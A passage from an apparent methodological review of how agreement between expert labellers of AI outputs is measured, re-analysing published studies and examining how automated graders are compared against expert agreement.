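| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the full score | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Comparing pairs directly gave higher agreement than separate ratings on the strict measure but lower agreement on the soft one. This is because exactly one of the two students had no preference on 22 percent of prompts when they compared directly, versus 32 percent when the preferences came from separate ratings.

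A fifth of the labels in the paired format were "no preference". Together with the strict and soft agreement figures, this implies that the students preferred the same response on about 50 percent of prompts and opposite responses on 19 percent, and that neither had a preference on 9 percent. Agreement on the same labels is therefore 59 percent on the strict measure, 81 percent on the soft one, and 72 percent (50/69) if every prompt with a tie is discarded. Students choosing at random in the observed proportions would have agreed on 36 percent of prompts on the strict measure and 68 percent on the soft one. Anyone who always chose "no preference" would have scored 100 percent on the soft measure.

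Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences are more reliable than ratings, although developers often collect preferences because they expect them to be. The formats were also not interchangeable, since each student annotator's direct preference matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60 percent of the time. Disagreement tended to fall on different prompts, with a correlation of only 0.2 between its size in one format and its size in the other. The students had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", and specialists with a rubric might be more consistent.

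Removing the prompts on which the two students' scores were three or more points apart raised weighted kappa for separate ratings from 0.48 to 0.70. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality, but deleting the largest disagreements must raise agreement, whatever the quality of the remaining labels.

### Several codes on one output

Experts often tag an output with every fault that applies. Suppose one physician tags an answer with "missing information" and "false statement", and another tags it with "missing information" and "outdated advice". The Jaccard overlap is the number of tags that both used divided by the number that at least one used, which is 1/3. A stricter measure, MASI, reduces the Jaccard overlap unless the two sets are identical, but reduces it less if one set contains the other.

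The alternative is to treat each code as a separate yes/no decision and count how many decisions match. If the codebook has ten codes and the physicians match on eight, they agree 80 percent of the time. If the codebook grows to forty codes and each physician's tags stay the same, they match on 38, or 95 percent. Agreement rises only because the 30 added codes, which neither physician applied, count as matches.

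In *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people tagged four news sentences using 31 bias codes. For the second sentence, one person chose two codes and another chose three others. Their Jaccard overlap is 0, but they agree on 26 of the 31 codes (84 percent) because neither chose them. Observed agreement across all four sentences is 0.91, but it falls to 0.76 when the 20 codes that nobody used are excluded.

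As with unused categories, the unused codes don't affect Scott's correction, which gives 0.23 with or without them, but they inflate Gwet's AC1, which falls from 0.90 to 0.65 when they are removed. Four sentences are far too few to judge the taggers, but unused codes would affect the two coefficients in the same way in a larger sample.

Agreement that a code doesn't apply is sometimes worth counting. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, where most boxes should be empty and the empty ones matter. The same could be true of a clinician who has to rule out each of ten dangers in a chatbot's answer. Whether to count these agreements depends on whether the labellers considered every code, which researchers can't tell from the labels alone. Jaccard overlap leaves out codes that neither person used, and when neither used any code it is 0/0,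 so researchers have to decide what value to give it.

### Marked passages

Agreement on marked passages is also difficult to measure because experts choose which passages to mark, so there is no fixed list of items to compare. Researchers usually treat one expert's marks as the reference and score the other's against them. Precision is the share of the second expert's marks that the reference covers, recall is the share of the reference that the second expert's marks cover, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

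Suppose one expert marks a drug dose 20 characters long and another marks the whole 50-character sentence that contains it. F1 is 0 if only exact matches count and 1 if any overlap counts. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) give partial credit for the share of characters covered. The overlap covers 20/20 characters of the shorter span and 20/50 of the longer one, so F1 is 0.57. They also calculate a "hard" version, in which an overlap counts only if both annotators gave the passage the same category.

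The matching rule also has a large effect on real data. When Almaghout and colleagues compared annotators who had marked errors in the same machine translations, F1 was 0.51 if any overlap counted as a match and 0.43 if overlap was counted by character. F1 was 0.45 for errors that both annotators called major and 0.33 for those that both called minor. It was only 0.10 for identifying segments with no errors. Most segments were several paragraphs long, and at least one annotator will usually find a small error in a long translation, even a nearly perfect one.

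F1 does not correct for chance, and it gives no credit for two marks that are close together but don't overlap. The gamma measure, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, deals with both problems. It first pairs the two experts' marks as closely as possible, leaving some unpaired if necessary. It then adds up the differences in position and category and compares the total with what chance would produce. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and there is no lower limit.

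Gamma is undefined when one of the experts marks nothing, so researchers have to skip those outputs. This is a serious gap for error marking, because researchers would want to know about an output in which one expert finds three errors and another finds none. Kasner and colleagues therefore score such outputs separately, as 1/(1 + number of marks). The score is 1 if neither expert marked anything and 0.25 if one marked three passages and the other marked none.

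Good agreement on passages doesn't imply agreement on the verdict on the whole text. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark passages that read like low-quality AI writing. Between 64 and 80 percent of one editor's marks overlapped with another's. But when the editors judged whether each whole text was "slop", kappa for the three pairs was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. They gave this verdict before marking any passages, and they evidently differed on how many bad passages a text needs to count as slop.

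### Written comments

Alpha can in principle measure agreement between free texts, since it needs only a measure of distance between any two labels. Observed disagreement is then the average distance between comments on the same output, and expected disagreement is the average distance between comments on different outputs.

Alpha depends heavily on the distance used. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, applied four distances to the same crowdsourced translations from Japanese to English. Alpha was 0.17 with GLEU and 0.18 with BLEU, two measures designed for translations that count shared sequences of words. It was higher, at 0.28, with a simple count of the character edits that turn one text into the other, and 0.45 with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of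 the words' meanings in context. All four values are well below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667, yet Braylan and colleagues regard the translations as mostly reliable.

They trace the problem to alpha's use of averages. Two good translations of a sentence can differ a lot in wording, so the average distance is never close to zero. They propose a measure called sigma, which is the share of distances between translations of the same sentence that are smaller than about 95 percent of the distances between translations of different sentences. Sigma is 0.81 with GLEU and 0.90 with BERTScore, which fits the quality of the data better than alpha does.

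Sigma is easy to interpret, but expert comments can score high on it even when the experts disagree. Two clinicians who comment on the same answer about infant fever will both write about babies, temperatures and doctors. Their comments will be closer to each other than to comments on mouth ulcers, even if one writes "This is safe for a newborn" and the other writes "This is not safe for a newborn".

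*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures match experts' sense of similarity, using comments by teachers and AI models on maths lessons and student essays. Experienced teachers saw three comments on the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose content differed most, which is easier than rating similarity on a scale. Ten maths teachers made 640 such choices and seven English teachers made 458.

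The researchers then ran 36 automated measures on the same triplets and calculated how far each measure's choices were from the teachers', on a scale where 0 is a perfect match:

| Method | Maths lessons | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing each comment equally often | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Text embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
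| Asking GPT-4.1 for the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

BLEU and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) did no better than guessing on the maths comments. Embedding scores were also affected by style. When Nam and colleagues rewrote two comments in a more formal tone without changing their content, the similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17 to 82 percent, while those from two large language models changed by 5 percent or less.

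The table probably makes embeddings look somewhat worse than they are. GPT-4.1 picked a comment directly, but the researchers had to convert the embeddings' similarity scores into probabilities. If the three scores for a triplet are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, their formula gives the correct odd one out a probability of only 0.36, barely better than a guess. An embedding can therefore rank the comments correctly and still score close to the baseline.

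We also can't tell from the maths results how close GPT-4.1 came to expert level. Guessing averaged exactly 0.650, which is possible only if all the teachers' choices for each triplet fell on one comment. Each maths triplet must therefore have had a single judge or a unanimous panel. If it had a single judge, we don't know how often a second teacher would have chosen differently. GPT-4.1 matched the teachers' choice on 71 percent of the triplets they found easy and 44 percent of those they found hard, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better. Nam and colleagues recommend using a model to sort comments for human attention and checking it against experts in each new field.

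| Label format | Measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Weighted kappa, or alpha with a distance | The weights or distance can decide the result |
| Rating | ICC(2,1) | Falls when outputs are similar in quality |
| Rating | ICC(3,1) or correlation | Ignores differences in strictness |
| Average of several ratings | Spearman-Brown | Counts errors that all raters share as reliable |
| Preference | Share of matching choices | Depends on how ties count |
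| Several codes | Matching yes/no decisions | Unused codes inflate it |
| Several codes | Jaccard or MASI | Gives no credit for ruling a fault out |
| Marked passages | F1 | Depends on the matching rule, with no correction for chance |
| Marked passages | Gamma | Undefined if one person marks nothing |
| Written comment | Alpha with a text distance | Similar wording can hide opposite judgements |
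| Written comment | Odd one out | Shows which comment differs most, not whether any two agree |

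## How far experts agree in practice, and how automated graders are compared with them

Experts who label AI outputs agree closely on some tasks and barely better than chance on others, sometimes within a single study. Researchers often treat this agreement as the standard an automated grader has to reach. The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because studies calculate agreement differently.

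### Agreement in four fields

In GDPval's blinded comparisons, three professionals judged each piece of AI work against a human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two professionals as 1 minus the gap between their scores, so a tie against a preference counts as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8 percent. If there were no ties, two professionals would have preferred the same work about 71 percent of the time, but the same average could also come from identical verdicts on 60 percent of comparisons, opposite preferences on 18 percent, and a tie against a preference on 22 percent.

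Verdicts given without regard to the work would score at least 50 percent on this measure, and more if most verdicts went the same way. For example, if professionals preferred the human's work 90 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 82 percent. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the least capable models, whose work the professionals rarely preferred. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha with a distance function can both handle ordered scores.

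For HealthBench, physicians marked whether a chatbot's answer met each criterion in a rubric. OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 percent, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Borgohain and Mariathas re-analysed 60,896 of the labels, by 186 physicians, and found that two physicians labelling the same case (one criterion applied to one answer) agreed about 78 percent of the time. Usually only two physicians labelled each case. However, 77 percent of the labels were "met", so physicians labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed 65 percent of the time. Scott's pi is therefore a little under 0.4.

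OpenAI's lower range may come from a measure such as macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. For two physicians with the rates above, F1 would be about 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of 0.69.

Radiologists' agreement varied much more. *MedTutor* (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns radiology reports into teaching material. Radiologists rated its output for 50 cases from 1 to 5. With the ratings merged into three bands, alpha for two of the radiologists ranged from 0.05 for multiple-choice questions to 0.66 for textbook summaries.

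Their more detailed results for three radiologists include an alpha of −0.23 for teaching text written by the model Llama 3.3, even though 94 percent of those ratings were within one point of each other and 50 percent matched exactly. When nearly all ratings are that close, pairing them at random would produce gaps just as small, and a modest difference in strictness between raters can push alpha below zero.

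Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied chatbot replies to people who had written about their distress on Reddit. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme labelled 60 replies, marking which of nine behaviours were present and how strong each was, from 1 to 4. The researchers combined these labels into three scores. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for offering another way to see the situation, and only 0.40 for endorsing the user's own interpretation of events (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.64). Endorsement also worried the researchers most, because it could entrench a distressed person's view of what had happened.

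### How dropped items distort agreement

Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, tested an AI agent that runs experiments on quantum devices. An AI model split the agent's claims into separate statements, and the lead physicist graded each one as correct, partly correct or wrong. A second physicist graded 212 of the statements without knowing which experimental session they came from. Beforehand, the researchers had sealed a prediction that the two would give the same grade at least 70 percent of the time. The two physicists gave the same grade 64.8 percent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.38.

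That figure covers only 145 of the 212 statements. Both physicists could also call a statement unverifiable, and the researchers left out every statement that either of them had put in that category:

| | Second physicist: graded | Second physicist: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead physicist: graded** | 145 | 43 | 188 |
| **Lead physicist: unverifiable** | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| **Total** | 161 | 51 | 212 |

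Both physicists marked only 8 of the same statements as unverifiable, when chance would have produced about 6. Cohen's kappa for this table is 0.07, so they barely agreed more than chance would predict on which statements could be checked. The lead physicist marked as correct 32 of the 51 statements that the second physicist marked as unverifiable. This disagreement does not affect the 64.8 percent figure.

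If "unverifiable" counts as a fourth label, the physicists agreed on 102 of 212 statements, or 48 percent. If they had had to grade every statement, agreement could have been from 44 to 76 percent, depending on how they graded the 67 that were left out. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their figure covers only the statements that both experts graded.

The dropped statements were also unevenly distributed. The second physicist called between 8 and 12 statements unverifiable in each of five sessions but only 2 in the remaining one, where the two physicists agreed on just 42 percent of the statements they both graded. The choice of expert also made a large difference to that session's score, which was 0.53 from the lead physicist and 0.80 from the second. The agent worked without most of its knowledge base in that session and one other. Both physicists scored every session with the full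 knowledge base above those two, but the smallest gap in the second physicist's scores was 0.002.

### Why figures from different studies can't be ranked

| Study | Experts | Label | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in 44 occupations, three per output | Better of two pieces of work | Matches, with half credit for a tie against a preference | 71% |
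| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Criterion met or not met | Matching labels | 78% |
| Jang and colleagues | Two radiologists | Rating from 1 to 5, merged into three bands | Alpha with interval distance | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Chi and colleagues | Two annotators with clinical training | Strength of a behaviour | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Gomez and colleagues | Two physicists | Correct, partly correct or wrong | Matching labels, without unverifiable statements | 65% |

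This table doesn't establish that physicians agree more than physicists or the professionals in GDPval, partly because chance agreement was about 65 percent for the physicians' labels but could have been as low as 50 percent in GDPval. Scored by GDPval's method, direct comparisons of chatbot responses by Dsouza and Kovatchev's computer science students show 70 percent agreement, almost the same as the professionals'. But the students were judging different outputs and may have used ties at a different rate, so they weren't necessarily almost as reliable.

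Correcting for chance doesn't make the figures comparable, because the coefficients also depend on how common each label is. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves, using the same procedure throughout. Their average pairwise agreement was 90 percent for commercial issues and 88 percent for fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.37 for the first and 0.73 for the second. Fewer than 14 percent of the labels for commercial issues were positive, so most of the agreement was on texts where the topic was absent. With so few positive labels, changing a single one can change alpha a great deal.

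Measured agreement also depends on the scale and the choice of outputs. *RECITE* (2026), a study of AI-revised eligibility criteria, compared an automated grader with ten experts. Weighted kappa was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, but plain kappa was 0.29 for yes-or-no labels. Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies with low and high endorsement, which probably gave a higher kappa than a random sample would have.

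Comparisons are safer within a study, where the same experts label the same outputs on the same form. The gap between 0.80 for soothing and 0.40 for endorsement suggests that endorsement is harder to judge, although with 60 replies the two intervals overlap slightly.

### Expert agreement as a yardstick for automated graders

Researchers often conclude that an automated grader can do the experts' job if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, uses this comparison to justify scoring a whole benchmark with automated graders. The reasoning has some force, because it is hard to justify rejecting a grader for disagreeing with an expert if another expert would have disagreed just as often.

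GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, didn't quite reach this standard. It agreed with individual professionals 65.7 percent of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. Chance agreement is at least 50 percent, so the grader's margin over chance was at least 24 percent smaller than the professionals'. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often failed on them or was likely to be unreliable, for instance on tasks that needed internet access. Agreement was lower on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The grader is therefore less trustworthy for comparing OpenAI's strongest models with their rivals, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

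On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 as a grader, about the same as the 0.69 estimated above for two physicians. Macro F1 suits this comparison because a grader that marked every criterion "met" would match 77 percent of the physicians' labels but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. However, a grader could score much higher than GPT-4.1 on these labels. If each case has two physicians and the score compares the grader with each of them, a grader that was right whenever the physicians were unanimous would score at least 0.81, however it graded the other cases. So GPT-4.1 must have contradicted unanimous physicians on some cases. An ordinary third physician would sometimes do this too, but we can't tell from 0.709 how many of GPT-4.1's errors were on unanimous cases.

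Nakamura and colleagues tested the inference on a larger scale by having 13 language models label the same political texts with the same instructions. They divided the 14 studies into two groups according to how well the three human coders agreed:

| | Average alpha between people | Alpha between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

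The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. Models also agreed less with human coders on texts that the coders themselves disagreed about. In the higher-agreement studies, models matched one coder on about 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed, but on 66 percent of those where the other two split. Nakamura and colleagues therefore argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, and that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels over model labels on quality alone.

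Nakamura and colleagues make a good case against treating every disagreement with a person as the model's error. But the models passed most easily where agreement between people, the standard they had to meet, was lowest. In one study, on emotive rhetoric, alpha between the three people was −0.02, so even random labels would have met the standard. For another study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules, which raised alpha between people from 0.27 to 0.64. A model with an alpha of 0.30 would have passed under the old instructions and failed under the new ones, with no change in its own performance. Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more than these coders, who had no training or practice round. The texts were also not AI outputs.

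### Why averaged expert ratings flatter a grader

Many studies compare the grader with the average of several experts' ratings, but compare the experts with each other in pairs. An average is easier to agree with because it is more reliable than any one expert's ratings. Chi and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a grader can agree with the average more than two experts agree with each other, and that this doesn't show the grader outperforms them.

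We can estimate the size of this advantage by asking how well one more expert would have done. Suppose that the experts are equally reliable, that their errors are independent, and that any two of them correlate at r. Another expert of the same kind would correlate with the average of k experts at

r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

If any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.40, one expert's ratings would correlate at 0.48 with the average of two others, 0.55 with the average of five and 0.60 with the average of sixteen. An automated grader exactly as good as one expert would therefore appear to beat the experts if its correlation with the average were compared with their correlations with each other.

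Weighted kappa behaves in nearly the same way, so the formula gives a fairer standard for the two graders that Chi and colleagues tested:

| Behaviour | Two experts | A third expert against their average (estimate) | Graders against their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Offering another view | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing the user's view | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

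The better grader scores 0.71 on offering another view, which is above the experts' 0.69 but below what a third expert would probably reach. The graders exceed that fairer standard only on endorsement, where the figure of 0.40 is very uncertain.

The effect is larger with more experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated model responses, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was only 0.158. The grader's correlation with the experts' average was substantially higher, which the study presents as evidence that the grader agrees with expert opinion more consistently than the experts agree with one another. But by the formula, a seventeenth expert's ratings would have correlated with that average at about 0.34, more than double the correlation between two individual experts.

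An average of the experts' scores is a reasonable reference if the grader is meant to predict a panel's score. To test whether the grader can replace one expert, researchers should compare it with individual experts, or compare each expert with the average of the others. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between its grader and each of five experts.

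*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test. It replaces each person in turn with the model, recalculates alpha each time, and checks whether the results are statistically equivalent to the original alpha. The model passed on film ratings but not on political fact-checking. Like other forms of the yardstick, this test is too easy when people hardly agree, because replacing one person's labels with random ones would barely change alpha.

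### What matching expert agreement leaves unproved

An automated grader can agree with one group of people and not another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a grader with two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, so a developer can't use reliability alone to decide which panel to follow.

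Agreement measured on one kind of output may also not carry over to another. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether an automated grader could replace a human reviewer, using one expert's marks as the reference. The grader passed the test for solutions written by people but failed it for those written by AI models. Its correlation with the experts on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 for the human solutions to 0.62 for the AI ones. Testing the grader only on human work would therefore have overstated how well it performs on AI outputs.

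Agreement does not establish that the labels are right, since the grader may make the same mistakes as the experts. Correlation also does not show whether the grader is too lenient. In the MedTutor study, radiologists rated the relevance of the papers the system retrieved at 2.88 out of 5 on average, while four automated graders averaged 4.20. Both the radiologists and the graders rated MedGemma's finished teaching material higher than Llama's on average, but the graders' scores were about half a point higher than the radiologists'. Such graders could help a developer choose between two models, but they would pass too much material if the developer accepted anything rated 4 or above.

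## Why experts disagree about the same output

Two clinicians may label the same answer about a baby's fever differently for several reasons. One may have overlooked the sentence about going to hospital. The parent may not have given the baby's age, or the rubric may not cover omissions, leaving each clinician to fill the gap in their own way. They may share a standard but differ in severity, so that one deducts one point for a missing warning and the other deducts two. Or they may have different standards, for instance if only one of them thinks a chatbot should refer every parent of a newborn to a doctor.

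All of these lower an agreement coefficient, but they need different remedies:

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The labeller changes the label on a second look | Recheck the label against the output |
| Unclear criterion or missing context | Disagreement clusters on certain criteria or prompts | Reword the criterion or supply the missing facts |
| Different severity | One labeller is stricter by a similar amount throughout | Train labellers on examples, or estimate each one's severity and remove it |
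| Different standards | The gap depends on the criterion and survives discussion | Choose a standard openly, or keep the labels separate |

The causes can also combine. *OpenMTB-Audit*, described below, has cases in which missing facts exposed a difference in standards.

### Slips, missing context and unclear criteria

When experts discuss a disagreement, they often find that one of them overlooked something. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts checked texts for factual inconsistencies and then discussed the labels on which they differed. Of the labels they changed, 69.3 percent went from "consistent" to "inconsistent" because one expert had found a fault that the other had missed. The items were unusually hard ones on which a model had contradicted the original label.

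A majority vote is a poor remedy for overlooked faults. If each expert has a 40 percent chance of spotting a fault, a single expert misses it 60 percent of the time, but a majority of three misses it 65 percent of the time. Asking whoever found the fault to point it out works better. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used a similar method for labels on whether one sentence follows from another. Labellers gave a reason for each label, then later judged their own reasons and their colleagues'. They found errors in their own labels on 188 of 500 items, though the researchers had chosen items on which earlier labellers had disagreed.

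Experts are also inconsistent with themselves. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled the same texts again. Alpha between an expert's first and second labels averaged 0.514, compared with 0.383 to 0.405 between different experts. Some of the changes may reflect learning, but not all the disagreement between two experts comes from their different views.

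Missing context can make experts disagree, and it is harder to fix once labelling is done. Two oncologists labelled 50 cases for *OpenMTB-Audit*, a safety benchmark for AI advice on cancer treatment, and agreed on 34, with a kappa of 0.553. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) traces 7 of the 16 disagreements to missing clinical information. One oncologist matched the benchmark's labels on all 50 cases, and the study suggests the other may have followed preferred clinical practice where it differed from the benchmark's definitions.

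Better criteria can raise agreement a great deal. VERA-MH is a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations. Two clinicians gave the same rating only 43 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent expected by chance, given how often they used each rating. Belli and colleagues blamed limited training and response options that were hard to tell apart.

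For the later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the team revised the rubric and gave six clinicians a 30-item form with guidance on each item. The clinicians trained beforehand, and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.77. The clinicians and conversations had also changed, so we can't attribute this result to the form and training alone. The researchers also warn that agreement may be inflated because all six clinicians worked for the same company. Serious disagreements remained. The most common mismatch was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because a different answer to a single item could change the whole rating.

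In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two raters without clinical training reached a kappa of 0.80 on chatbot responses to people with psychosis. Reese and colleagues developed the seven yes/no criteria with clinicians and refined those on which raters agreed poorly in a trial. Clear criteria can therefore produce high agreement without experts, but partly because they settle contested questions in advance. One criterion counts any challenge to a delusion as a fault, although the paper also cites guidelines that advise clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A clinician who favours gentle questioning would still have to mark such questioning as a fault.

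Revising a labelling task doesn't always make experts agree. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked five medical claims against published abstracts, and agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract. A rubric can't make experts agree on whether the evidence supports a claim if they disagree about which evidence is relevant.

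### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that much expert disagreement about mental health responses comes from experts using different standards. They wrote prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how directly the user described the problem, and collected 360 responses from four models. They chose three psychiatrists for their different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients. In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists went through the rating scales, practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

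| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average, Rater A | Average, Rater B | Average, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
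| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC(2,1), which measures the absolute agreement of single ratings, is below 0.40, the usual threshold for "fair" reliability. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56.

Raters disagreed most about responses on psychosis, suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for those that might support self-harm, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.26).

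In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described three clinical approaches. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether a response would lead the user to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure if it made the user close the chat. Expert C stressed that a response suitable for one cultural community might be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has little information about the user's circumstances.

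These accounts make it plausible that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards. But only one psychiatrist took each approach, so we can't separate the effects of the approach from those of the person. The interviewers also asked the psychiatrists to explain ratings they had already given, and people may find principled reasons for choices they made on impulse.

Jafari and colleagues take Rater C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the responses than the other raters did, which would fit C's low scores for empathy and boundaries. This part of their explanation conflicts with the published rubric, in which a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C considered the responses less harmful than the other raters did, but also worse on boundaries and empathy.

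### What the negative alpha for boundaries means

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92 percent), while Expert A used 3, 4 and 5. Expert C reported giving high grades only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

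These are different standards, but the rubric probably widened the gap. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A response that has no disclaimer, avoids diagnosis and refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer and A on the rest. With separate yes/no questions about disclaimers, overstepping and referral, A and C might have agreed on what most responses contained and disagreed only about how much a disclaimer matters. Clinicians using the later VERA-MH rubric don't have to judge that themselves, because it rates a failure to disclose AI status as suboptimal but with low potential for harm.

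Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as disagreement worse than chance, and write that when one rater scored high, "others systematically scored low". This is true of the raters' averages. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that C disliked the very responses that A preferred. A steady offset can make alpha negative even when two experts rank every response identically:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
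|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient expert** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Strict expert** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Alpha is −0.47 here with either the interval or the ordinal distance. Two ratings of the same response always come from different experts, so they are two points apart. Two ratings drawn at random from all eight often come from the same expert, so they tend to be closer together. Observed disagreement is therefore higher than expected disagreement, although the ratings correlate perfectly. ICC(2,1) is 0.11, which is low but positive.

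The psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries also combine a negative alpha with a small positive ICC(2,1) of 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123). ICC(2,1) is positive only if, on average across the three pairs of raters, both raters tend to give higher scores to the same responses. If Jafari and colleagues used squared differences for alpha, the two coefficients and the raters' average scores together imply a correlation of about 0.3 between raters once the differences between those averages are removed. One pair could still have ranked the responses in opposite ways, but that can't have been the general pattern.

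Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A rated 4 (96 percent). But C also gave a 2 to 169 of the other 190 responses (89 percent), so A's rating was little help in predicting C's.

Researchers can correct a steady offset statistically. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of summaries. For any two neighbouring points on the scale, the model sets the log-odds of the higher rating as:

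quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − threshold between the two points

If one rater is a unit more severe than another, the stricter rater's odds of giving the higher rating are about 2.7 times lower for every summary. Because the model estimates severity separately, a summary's quality score no longer depends on whether its rater was strict. But the model gives each rater one severity for all dimensions, and Rater C was the strictest on boundaries and the most generous on harm. A separate severity for each dimension would fit better, although it still wouldn't show which rater's severity is right.

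### How little of the disagreement in HealthBench belongs to individual physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in HealthBench's "met" and "not met" labels into three parts. The physician's general strictness accounted for 2.4 percent and the criterion for 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

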